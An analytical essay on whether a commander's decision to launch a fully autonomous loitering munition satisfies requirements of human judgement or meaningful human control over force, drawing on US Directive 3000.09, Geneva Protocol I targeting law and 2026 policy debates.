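# Whether deploying a fully autonomous weapon can count as human judgement over the use of force

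## Autonomous weapons, the commander's role and the question

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly to defend ships and bases against incoming missiles and aircraft. Newer kinds can search an area of ground for hours and strike whatever their software classifies as a target, with nobody watching. Many governments and campaigners want a person to remain in charge of the force these weapons use, though they word the demand differently. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, asks for "meaningful human control".

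A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon has clearly made a decision, but that decision may not count as the human judgement that such rules require if the commander cannot foresee the conditions in which the weapon will fire.

### Definitions and classes of weapon

States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. Much of the debate borrows the definition in Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). Under the January 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the omission of "human", but it changes little because the new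 glossary defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from June 2026 to issue an update, with a review every year afterwards.

Activation is the step by which a person makes the weapon able to attack. With most munitions it happens at or near launch, and the word "deployment" covers both. Selection means choosing a particular object to strike. An engagement is one application of force to one target. The US definition therefore depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The sophistication of the software hardly matters, so a crude weapon can count as autonomous when a very advanced one does not.

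A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to an enemy aircraft that a pilot has picked out. A group has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a particular model. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the old text, wrote in *Noteworthy* that he thought this was the most significant clarification in the new one. Some cases are still unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for tanks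 one at a time, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that a person chose.

A supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can stop an engagement. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, fires at incoming missiles this way. Aegis, the combat system of many US Navy ships, and Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, each have several modes with different levels of autonomy. Both have been involved in fatal accidents.

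No human supervisor can change the attacks of a fully autonomous weapon. People often call such weapons "human out of the loop", but the US directive has no separate name for them because its definition of an autonomous weapon system covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and destroys them, and Just Security's article describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. More recent cases are less clear. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as able to find and attack targets without a radio link to an operator. A 2021 United Nations report pointed to similar use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, though the manufacturer disputes that.

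A weapon's class depends on how a force uses it as well as on what it can do. Anduril, a US defence company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. Used this way, the drone is semi-autonomous. The same drone would be supervised if the operator only watched, and could be fully autonomous if the radio were off.

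The Congressional Research Service stresses that US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any.

### An example

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Its makers have programmed it to attack armoured vehicles. It will fly over 100 square kilometres for six hours, out of radio contact throughout, so no one can see what its sensors detect or call it back.

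Under the US definitions this munition is clearly autonomous, because the commander has specified only a class of target, "armoured vehicles", and not a particular vehicle or formation. It is also fully autonomous, because nobody can supervise it without a radio link. It differs most from a semi-autonomous weapon when communications fail. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost its link, not select targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The loitering munition is designed to select such targets without a link.

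Commanders have reason to want fully autonomous weapons because an enemy can make a remotely piloted drone useless by jamming its radio signals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, regards this as the strongest operational case for autonomy. The group adds that the risk of striking the wrong target is also highest when signals are jammed, because no one can intervene.

The limits of six hours and 100 square kilometres also matter because the 2023 directive requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. Scharre reads this as ruling out any autonomous weapon without limits on time and area. A weapon that cannot keep to those limits must break off the engagement or request further input from an operator. A munition out of radio contact can only break off.

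### From design to engagement

Engineers are the first of many people to make decisions about the munition before the commander does. They choose the sensors and produce the software that distinguishes armoured vehicles from everything else. In older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, programmers wrote the rules as if-then instructions, so an engineer could trace any output to its cause. Modern systems acquire their rules by training on large sets of examples, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that no one can reliably predict their behaviour on inputs unlike those examples. The engineers know the weapon better than anyone who handles it later, but they do not know in which war, district or season someone will launch it.

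In the United States, a weapon like this one also needs senior approval before formal development begins. The munition fits none of the exemptions, which cover semi-autonomous weapons, certain supervised weapons that defend against attack and target only equipment, and some non-lethal uses such as jamming. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They rely on a plan of how forces would use the weapon.

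Engineers and military evaluators then test the weapon in simulations and on ranges. The 2023 directive calls for realistic conditions and "adaptive adversaries", meaning an enemy who jams, hides and sets out decoys. The testers learn how the weapon performed in the conditions they arranged, and can use the results to define its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which they have established its performance.

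Before a state adopts a weapon, government lawyers review whether using it would break international law. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to conduct this legal weapons review. The United States is not a party but conducts reviews under its own directives. This munition needs a preliminary review before formal development and a completed one before fielding, when senior officials must approve the weapon a second time. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals, but not the law. The lawyers know the design, the test results and the intended use, but they assess a type of weapon rather than a particular attack.

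The commander decides to deploy the munition, choosing it for a particular mission, setting the area and the hours, and giving the order, which an operator may carry out. The commander is the first person in the chain who knows about the particular battle, including what the mission is for, where enemy vehicles probably are, where friendly troops are, and where civilians were at the last report. The commander knows what training and manuals convey about the munition, and the directive requires these to cover its capabilities and limitations "in realistic operational conditions". The commander also has expectations about the coming six hours, some better founded than others.

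After the launch no person acts. A sensor on the munition detects an object, the software compares the signal with its model of an armoured vehicle, and if the match is close enough, the object becomes a target. This step is target selection, and no human knows at that moment which object has been selected. Engagement follows seconds or minutes later, when the munition dives and explodes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, describes an engagement more broadly, as the entire sequence from detection to strike, which soldiers call the "kill chain". Under either description, the munition does all of this by itself. The commander may learn what it hit from a later reconnaissance flight, or never.

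Some of the dispute comes from saying that the munition "decides" what to hit. Heller rejects that word in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. In his view, autonomous weapons execute rules that people gave them, and when one of them kills, the humans who determined which kinds of people and objects it would target have decided to kill. On this account, the human decision comes before anyone knows which vehicle the munition will find. Heller quotes and disagrees with Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, who held that a human being should "decide afresh" on each occasion for using force.

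### The rules on targeting

Three rules of the law of armed conflict define what a commander must judge. They appear in Additional Protocol I, and states widely accept them as binding even on countries that are not party to it.

Distinction requires those who fight to tell soldiers from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to direct attacks only at soldiers and military objects. An enemy tank is a lawful target, while an armoured van carrying cash for a bank ordinarily is not, although the two might produce similar sensor readings in some respects. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so whether an attacker may target a tank's crew can change from one minute to the next.

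Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no fixed ratio between the two. Attacking a tank alone in a field raises no difficulty, but attacking the same tank beside a crowded clinic might, depending partly on what the tank was doing there and how much its destruction would help.

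The rule on precautions in attack governs conduct, and the treaty addresses much of it to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. With the loitering munition, the commander can take some of these steps before launch, for instance by choosing an area with few people in it, but cannot call off the attack after launch.

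Heller expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do, because fear, fatigue and bias distort human decisions in combat. He may be right, but better compliance would not show that anyone had exercised human judgement, meaning a person's informed assessment of whether force should be used. For example, if a munition hit only enemy tanks for six hours, it could still be unclear whether anyone had judged those strikes.

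### The argument in four premises

The case against counting deployment as human judgement can be set out in four premises.

1. The requirement is for judgement about the attack. A sound decision to buy the weapon, or a sound opinion of it in general, is not enough.
2. Judgement about an attack needs knowledge of its circumstances: what the object is, who is near it, and what its destruction would achieve.
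3. At deployment the commander cannot foresee those circumstances. When the munition leaves its launcher, the vehicle it will strike in the fifth hour may be 30 kilometres away, and so may the people who will be standing beside it.
4. Neither the makers' predictions nor the results of tests fill the gap. The makers and testers know the munition, but they know less than the commander about where it is going.

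If all four hold, deploying the munition does not satisfy the requirement.

The argument is narrower than Heyns's. He held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person, so he would have objected to its use even by a commander with perfect foresight. The four premises give no reason to object in that case, because they concern only the commander's lack of knowledge. They also do not rule out supervised weapons, since an operator who sees the vehicle and can stop the strike might supply the judgement after launch.

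Disagreements over whether deploying a fully autonomous weapon counts as human judgement can be about interpretation or fact. The interpretive questions are what the requirement for human judgement is about and how much knowledge judgement demands. They are harder to answer because lawyers dispute whether "the attack" is the deployment or each engagement. The factual questions are what a commander can foresee and what others can reliably tell the commander, and the answers vary with the weapon and the place.

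## What human judgement over force requires

Whether the requirement is for judgement about the attack, as in premise 1, depends partly on whose requirement it is. The United States asks for judgement, while campaigners and many other states ask for control, by which most of them mean something stricter.

### The clause in the US directive

The US standard is a single sentence in Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 directive contained the same clause. In an official news item, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) reported that the core of the policy had not changed.

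Read literally, the clause obliges developers to build weapons with which a commander could exercise judgement, but it does not oblige any particular commander to exercise it. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, do require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The directive's glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "target selection", but not "judgment" or "appropriate".

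Even so, the wording supports part of premise 1. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise judgement, while the senior officials who approve a weapon must verify that its design, interfaces and training make that judgement possible. The officials' approval, however careful, therefore cannot be the judgement itself.

The directive's wording gives less support to the idea that someone must judge each strike. Before formal development, the officials check that the design allows for judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", so the department expects some of the judgement to take place during planning, before anyone has found a target. "The use of force" could also mean either a single strike or a whole mission. Since the directive provides a route for approving weapons that nobody supervises, its drafters must have thought that at least some deployments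 of such weapons could meet the standard.

### Judgement without control

The fullest official explanation of the clause is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for a group of government experts in Geneva. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon.

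According to the paper, "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement might be more appropriate in that role. According to Just Security, US diplomats had similarly described the standard in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment.

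This standard is flexible, but it still requires some human judgement. The United States also wrote that a commander who uses autonomous functions must make the legal judgements that distinction and proportionality call for. So however little involvement is "appropriate", someone has to judge that the targets are military and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

The paper then argues that control is not sufficient for judgement. It gives the example of an operator who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike it recommends. This operator exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The example is convincing, and evidence on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice, suggests that such operators exist.

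The paper does not show that judgement is possible without control, because it includes no case of a person who has judgement but lacks control. Suppose a commander has watched an enemy headquarters for three days and knows that no civilians enter it. The commander launches a munition that nobody can recall and that can strike only inside the perimeter, within the next ten minutes. After the launch the commander has no control, yet has judged the strike about as well as anyone could. Artillery officers are routinely in this position because they cannot call back a shell. It would be odd to say that they never exercise judgement over the use of force.

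Two of the paper's examples come close to this case. In one, an autonomous weapon is confined to an area that is itself a military objective, such as a headquarters complex. The United States compares this use to artillery. In the other, the weapon detects a signal specific to military equipment, such as enemy radar emissions. In both, the commander has good reason to believe before launch that whatever the weapon strikes will be military. The weapon does not need to make a legal assessment because the commander has already made it.

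The converse case works, though, because the commander is well informed. The commander of the loitering munition in the earlier example lacks control and also lacks most of the knowledge that made up for the missing control at the headquarters. Separating judgement from control therefore answers the objection that nobody can intervene, but not the objection that the commander does not know enough.

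The United States also argues that automation can carry out a person's judgement. One of its examples is a collision-avoidance system on Air Force aircraft. If a pilot is about to fly into the ground, the system takes over the controls, pulls the aircraft clear and hands control back. It overrides the pilot's actions to do what the pilot wants. But a pilot's wish not to hit the ground has practically no exceptions, while a commander's wish to destroy armoured vehicles has many, including vehicles whose crews are surrendering and vehicles parked beside a clinic. Automation can carry out a standing intention faithfully when the exceptions are few or the software can recognise them. Otherwise, it may follow the instruction in cases where the person who gave it would not have wanted it to.

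The United States also acknowledged in the paper that even an attack on an authorised target could count as an "unintended engagement" if the facts change significantly after the authorisation, for instance because the two sides agree to a ceasefire. So a judgement that was sound at launch may no longer hold when the weapon fires.

The United States opposed making "human control" the standard. It argued that delegations interpret the term differently, and that methods of control vary so much between weapons that lessons from one may not apply to another. It added that existing weapons treaties aim at distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that control is only a means to these. It also denied that autonomy reduces control over force. A homing missile does what its user intended more often than an unguided one, although the user gives up steering it.

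### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. At least nine states referred to the concept at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, and at least 27 did so a year later. These counts come from *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to the states in the CCW from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

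The memorandum defines the concept as control over the selection and engagement of targets. It quotes Article 36's explanation that this means control over when, where and how people use weapons, "what or whom they are used against", and the effects. Human Rights Watch and IHRC add that humans should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", a condition that rules out most of what the US paper permits. In their view, only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee such control.

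Some of their reasons, such as that machines cannot feel empathy or understand the value of a life, have little to do with premise 1. The argument most relevant to it is about what they call prudential judgement, the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations. If judgement is this ability, a person cannot fully exercise it on a situation that has not yet arisen. The commander can apply principles to the situation at launch, or to an imagined later one, but the munition may encounter a different situation.

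Their legal argument supports the same conclusion. Proportionality requires a case-by-case analysis, traditionally based on what a reasonable commander would conclude. This standard presupposes a case to analyse, with an identifiable target and some evidence about its surroundings. It has never required complete knowledge, and a reasonable commander may be wrong about who is in a building.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC value human control largely because it lets people exercise judgement. They want human perception and judgement to inform the choice to use lethal force "in a specific instance". They could readily agree with the United States that an operator who approves every strike by reflex does not meet the standard, since such control is hardly meaningful. They disagree with the United States about whether a judgement made in advance, about an area or a kind of target, can replace a judgement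 about the individual strike.

Choosing between "appropriate" and "meaningful" does little to settle what human judgement requires. Human Rights Watch complained in 2013, and again after the 2023 reissue, that the department had not defined "appropriate". The complaint is fair, and a commander cannot work out the required level from the US explanation that it depends on context. But "meaningful" is no clearer. Just Security calls it equally ambiguous, and Human Rights Watch and IHRC wrote that states would have to agree on a shared definition for the standard to be useful. Some demands for control are also too strong to be workable. The Holy See told the CCW in 2015 that it is immoral to use a weapon whose behaviour "we cannot completely control", which would rule out even artillery shells, since a crosswind can push them off course.

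States have not converged since then. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states backed a September 2025 joint statement for meaningful human control in the treaty talks. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British doctrine combines the two, promising meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". A government could adopt any of these phrases without deciding whether a person must judge each strike. The condition about individual attacks would decide this if lawyers agreed on what an individual attack is.

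### The US standard in December 2026

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, sent senior leaders and commanders a memorandum setting out the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and listed seven projects to set the pace. One develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He also required new contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use".

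Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that this memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement. The memorandum's public text does not support the claim. It mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgement, and it cancels no directive by name, whereas the 2023 directive expressly cancelled the 2012 one. Outsiders cannot check the classified annex on certain special initiatives. The president's order in June to update the directive also suggests that it survived, since the order would have been strange if the department had already dropped the directive's central clause.

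Human Rights Watch had better grounds for worrying that the memorandum could weaken the requirement in practice. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", and he named testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate obstacles. The directive's own waiver covers only the senior reviews, not the judgement clause. But the directive is policy, not statute, so the board might be able to waive that clause. The memorandum does not settle whether it can, and there is no public sign that the board has tried.

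The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 may matter more, because it requires the updated directive to be consistent with a new set of principles. National security agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed", but leaves open whether this applies to each weapon while it is in flight. If it does, a munition out of radio contact is not controllable, and the update would have to be stricter than the 2023 text. If it is enough for engineers to correct the software between missions, the munition could pass. The memorandum refers to respect for the chain of command and never uses the phrase "human judgment".

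A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth with the opposite concern. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement over force. The update was due by 3 September. There appears to be no public report that the department issued it or missed the date, so the January 2023 wording is the latest that anyone outside the government can examine.

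Congress could give the standard a firmer basis by making it law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put provisions to do this into its draft of the annual defence bill (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which is stronger than the directive's requirement that designs allow for it. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an engagement. They would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. A provision from Senator Mark Kelly was meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee would also prohibit any use of autonomy or AI in decisions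 to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

The committee thus kept the word "judgment" but added several things that campaigners mean by "control". The loitering munition would probably not comply, because no one can supervise or stop it. A drone that loses its radio link to jamming would be a harder case, because its design permits supervision.

On the available evidence, these provisions are not law. The House committee's version, as Liang describes it, tells the Pentagon to take many of the same issues into account when updating its policy, but is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang judged in the summer that the Senate text's prospects were uncertain, and it is unclear what has happened to it since. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*,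 reported on 2 December that a new command for drones and other unmanned systems is to begin operating by October 2027. The officials in charge planned to confer with Congress by the end of December and noted that the secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not pass legislation.

### Which readings a deployment could satisfy

The competing standards differ in what a person has to judge, on what information, and how close to the moment of force.

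| Standard | What a person judges or controls | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2023 directive | "The use of force", without a definition | Knowledge of the weapon's capabilities and limits; feedback on its status | During planning or use |
| United States, 2018 paper | The lawfulness of the intended use, which may cover an area or a category of targets | Enough to apply distinction and proportionality | Before launch can be enough, unless the facts change significantly |
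| Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 2016 memorandum | The selection and engagement of targets in each individual attack | Human perception of the specific instance | When the weapon fires |
| Senate committee's 2026 text, as Liang describes it | The use of force, with "ultimate human responsibility" | Adequate monitoring data | Before launch and during operation |

Deployment satisfies the standard most easily if a person has to judge only the mission. The commander of the loitering munition decides that destroying enemy armour in the district is worth the risks and gives the order. This is a judgement about force, not just confidence in the weapon. But a worthwhile mission can include a strike that no reasonable commander would approve. Judging only the mission can also fall short of the minimum in the US paper, because distinction and proportionality apply to attacks, and a judgement about the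 mission addresses them only if the whole mission counts as one attack.

A commander might instead judge a class of targets within limits of place and time, deciding, for example, that any armoured vehicle found in this area during the next six hours is a lawful target and worth destroying. In an empty desert where only the enemy has armour, that judgement may be as well founded as the one about the headquarters, but in a town where banks use armoured vans, it is close to a guess. Relying on a signal that only military equipment emits would remove the risk of hitting a van. But the signal doesn't show who is standing next to the equipment, so it helps with distinction much more than with proportionality. The commander would still need some other reason to expect that few civilians will be nearby.

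Timing matters mainly because information goes out of date. An artillery officer's knowledge of a target has to stay accurate for perhaps a minute after firing, while the munition's commander needs it to stay accurate for up to six hours. The United States sets no limit in minutes or hours, and neither do Human Rights Watch and IHRC. In the US view, the deciding factor is whether the facts have changed significantly, which a commander without a radio link cannot find out.

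A requirement that a person judge each attack on its own circumstances rules out the munition if each strike is a separate attack. The commander does not know which vehicle the munition will choose in the fifth hour and so cannot have judged that strike. But if the law treats the launch and everything that follows as a single attack, the commander did judge an individual attack, and even the condition set by Human Rights Watch and IHRC might allow a deployment they meant to exclude.

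## The decision to deploy and the decision to attack

When a soldier aims a rifle at someone and fires, the decision to use the weapon is also the decision to attack that person. With a fully autonomous weapon, these may be two separate decisions. A commander who launches a loitering munition decides to use force against enemy armour in a district. That decision may not settle whether to strike a particular vehicle that the munition finds in its fifth hour of flight. If it does not, the software determines whether to strike, and no person judges whether that vehicle should be attacked.

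Lawyers mostly argue about this through the word "attack", because the main duties in the law of targeting apply to attacks.

### The legal meaning of an attack

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal relied on this definition in a 2005 judgment, which is cited in guidance from the Case Matrix Network, an organisation that helps lawyers prove international crimes. The definition does not limit the scale of an attack. A single shell is an act of violence, and an afternoon's bombardment arguably is too. The definition also leaves open whether launching a weapon that will choose its targets later is an act of violence or only preparation for one.

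The first paragraph of Article 57, on precautions, requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. It therefore covers the launch of the munition, whether or not the launch counts as the attack. The stricter duties, such as verifying the target, fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

The delegates who negotiated the treaty argued about that phrase. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) recounts that Switzerland thought it so unclear that it might burden junior soldiers with a responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden, among others, had similar concerns. But most delegations wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to make very serious decisions about civilians. The phrase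 therefore covers lieutenants as well as generals. Because the delegates were debating which people decide, their debate does not settle the case in which a person decides on a category of target and software picks the object.

On one reading, deploying the weapon is the attack. Article 57 refers to "deciding to launch" an attack, and proportionality depends on what the attacker expects, which a person can estimate beforehand. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) develops this reading in the most detail. It proposes that a force may lawfully use a weapon that selects its own targets even if the operator had no specific target in mind when activating it. To estimate civilian harm, the commander considers who is likely to be in the area while the weapon operates, how many military targets it could find there, and how reliably it identifies them. The expected military advantage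 can include diverting the enemy's attention or shaping the movement of its forces, which a whole mission might achieve but destroying one vehicle rarely would.

On the other reading, each engagement is an attack. Human Rights Watch, in *Making the Case* (2016), held that deciding to deploy a fully autonomous weapon is different from deciding to attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) told the CCW states that people must control target selection and engagement "for each individual attack". Article 57(3) gives this reading some support. It requires an attacker who can choose between several targets of similar military value to select the one whose destruction endangers civilians least. The munition selects a vehicle only after launch, when the commander has finished deciding, so the commander could apply the rule to the choice of district but hardly to the choice of vehicle.

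Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 take an intermediate view in their 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They place the attack at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone must make a legal judgement. One attack can include several uses of force against several objects, but a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They concede that nobody has defined how close together the objects must be or how long an attack can last. A salvo at a tank company would be one attack, while ten strikes scattered over 100 square kilometres and six hours would probably be several, though the paper offers no rule for deciding.

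Article 51 of the treaty partly limits how attackers may group targets. It forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separated military targets in a town as a single target. The drafters had area bombing in mind, and the rule does not apply to open country.

If the whole deployment counts as one attack, the commander has to know more, because the circumstances of the attack now include everything in the district for six hours. The commander can also weigh the total expected deaths against the total military gain, instead of judging each strike separately. Suppose the commander expects nine strikes on tanks in empty fields and one on a personnel carrier parked beside a clinic, where eight people will die. The strike by the clinic may well be disproportionate on its own, but eight deaths for ten vehicles might be judged proportionate. Roff and Moyes had a related fear that, as autonomy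 expands the idea of an attack, the commander will have too little information to make a judgement.

### Human Rights Watch's case for control over each attack

*Making the Case* replies to 16 contentions by defenders of autonomous weapons. The twelfth is that people need not control individual attacks if they control the weapon's design and deployment, because the weapon will then behave predictably.

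Human Rights Watch denies that a fully autonomous weapon will behave predictably. Parts of a large program can interact in untested ways, and a weapon that learns or adapts may respond to its surroundings in ways its programmers did not choose. If people control the weapon only before the attack, some unpredictability is almost impossible to avoid, and people cannot meaningfully control something unpredictable.

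The organisation draws three consequences from this. First, a weapon will have trouble complying with the law, which requires human judgement, because nobody can program it in advance to respond properly to situations that nobody can foresee. Second, programmers and commanders who could not predict what the weapon would do will mostly escape liability. Third, an unpredictable weapon cannot be relied on to keep to the ethical rules programmed into it, and letting it decide to use force in a specific situation crosses a moral threshold. The organisation argues that human control over individual attacks would address all three problems, because a person could apply judgement to the actual situation, would be linked to the harm, and could take moral considerations into account.

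This argument combines two kinds of ignorance. A commander may not know what the weapon will do in a given situation, and may not know which situations it will encounter. The evidence under Contention 12 is mostly about the first kind. Suppose engineers made the weapon's behaviour completely predictable, so that it struck every armoured vehicle it detected and never anything else. The commander would then know exactly what it would do if it detected an armoured vehicle beside a clinic, but not whether it would find one there.

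Human Rights Watch has a better argument in its reply to the first contention, about compliance with the law. It says that the proportionality of an attack depends on conditions at the time of the attack, not at the time of design or deployment. This applies even to a perfectly predictable weapon. Defenders can answer that the legal test is what the attacker expected, so a reasonable estimate is enough even if conditions turn out differently. That is correct, but it answers the argument only if the expectation that counts is the one at launch, which the two sides dispute.

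Another possible remedy for unpredictability is to use the weapon only where little unexpected is likely to happen, instead of having a person control every attack. Human Rights Watch considers deserts, undersea operations and rocket interception, and replies that armies rarely limit a weapon to such cases once they own it. Defenders of cluster munitions used to cite attacks on lone targets in unpopulated deserts, but armies then used the munitions in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This history is a serious reason to consider a ban, but it does not show that a commander who uses the weapon only in the desert has failed to judge the attack.

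The moral threshold is a separate matter because, like Heyns's objection, it does not depend on how much the commander foresaw.

### The launch as the human decision

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) place the human decision at programming and launch. They point out that a fully autonomous weapon always involves people, since someone has to set its parameters and someone has to decide to use it in a particular battle. People can therefore be responsible for an engagement that nobody controls. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters into an area where the two are mixed has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so has a commander who ordered it.

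In this example the operator commits the crime by using the weapon there, whichever civilian it later hits, which fits the view that deployment is the attack. The example is persuasive about responsibility, but a person can be responsible without having judged anything. For example, a driver who closes her eyes at a junction is responsible for the resulting crash because she did not look.

Schmitt and Thurnher think it is generally inappropriate for legal weapons reviews to assess proportionality before a weapon is used, because proportionality depends on the risk to civilians and the military advantage in the circumstances. They make an exception for a weapon built for one particular attack with predictable harm, such as some malware. Their reasoning also limits how much programming can contribute, since programmers, like reviewers, usually work before anyone knows the circumstances of the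 battle. That leaves the launch as the only human decision that could include a judgement about proportionality. A commander who launches a weapon that will strike five hours later has some of the same difficulty as the reviewer.

Jensen, an American law professor writing in the Naval War College's journal, takes the more radical position that the fixation on human control is a mistake, because what matters is whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not requiring a human to do it, and he thinks software may eventually do it as well as people or better. He argues that the legal standard should be the "best application possible", not the best that is humanly possible. He adds that states have never agreed that the law requires human control. Greece and Germany think it requires some, while Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief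 lawyer, said in 2019 that operating a weapon manually has no intrinsic value.

Roff and Moyes read Article 57 the opposite way. They argue that the law addresses people, and that the drafters meant those who plan or decide on attacks to use their own judgement in each one. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds a similar view. The lack of agreement among states supports Jensen's claim that there is no settled legal ban. It is weaker evidence that Article 57 allows software to "decide", a possibility the delegates did not address in their debate about ranks.

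Jensen argues that the law does not require human judgement about the munition's strikes, but the US directive requires it as a matter of policy. Even if he is right about the law, his argument is a reason to drop the directive's requirement and does not show that deploying the munition amounts to such judgement.

### Judgement spread over many people

A more promising defence starts from how armed forces already work. Jensen borrows an example from Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting. A pilot flies an F-16 to bomb an enemy position. A targeting cell, which includes a lawyer, has reviewed the target, and the pilot has been briefed on it. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, on the aircraft's computer for the moment of release, and on the bomb's guidance. The pilot never gathers intelligence on the target or analyses the law. Ekelhof concludes that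 control over targeting is distributed among many people, and that it is a mistake to look for it in whoever releases the weapon.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which draws on a three-part series in *International Law Studies*, applies the idea to a weapon's whole life. Designers embed judgement in the software when they choose training data, learning methods and the operator's display. Commanders exercise judgement when they decide whether to deploy the weapon, against which targets, where and for how long. Operators guide the weapon, observe it, and stop engagements that go wrong. Public debate focuses on operators, who may have the least control because they can become overloaded or bored, or defer to the machine. The limits a commander sets on a mission can matter more than a last-minute intervention.

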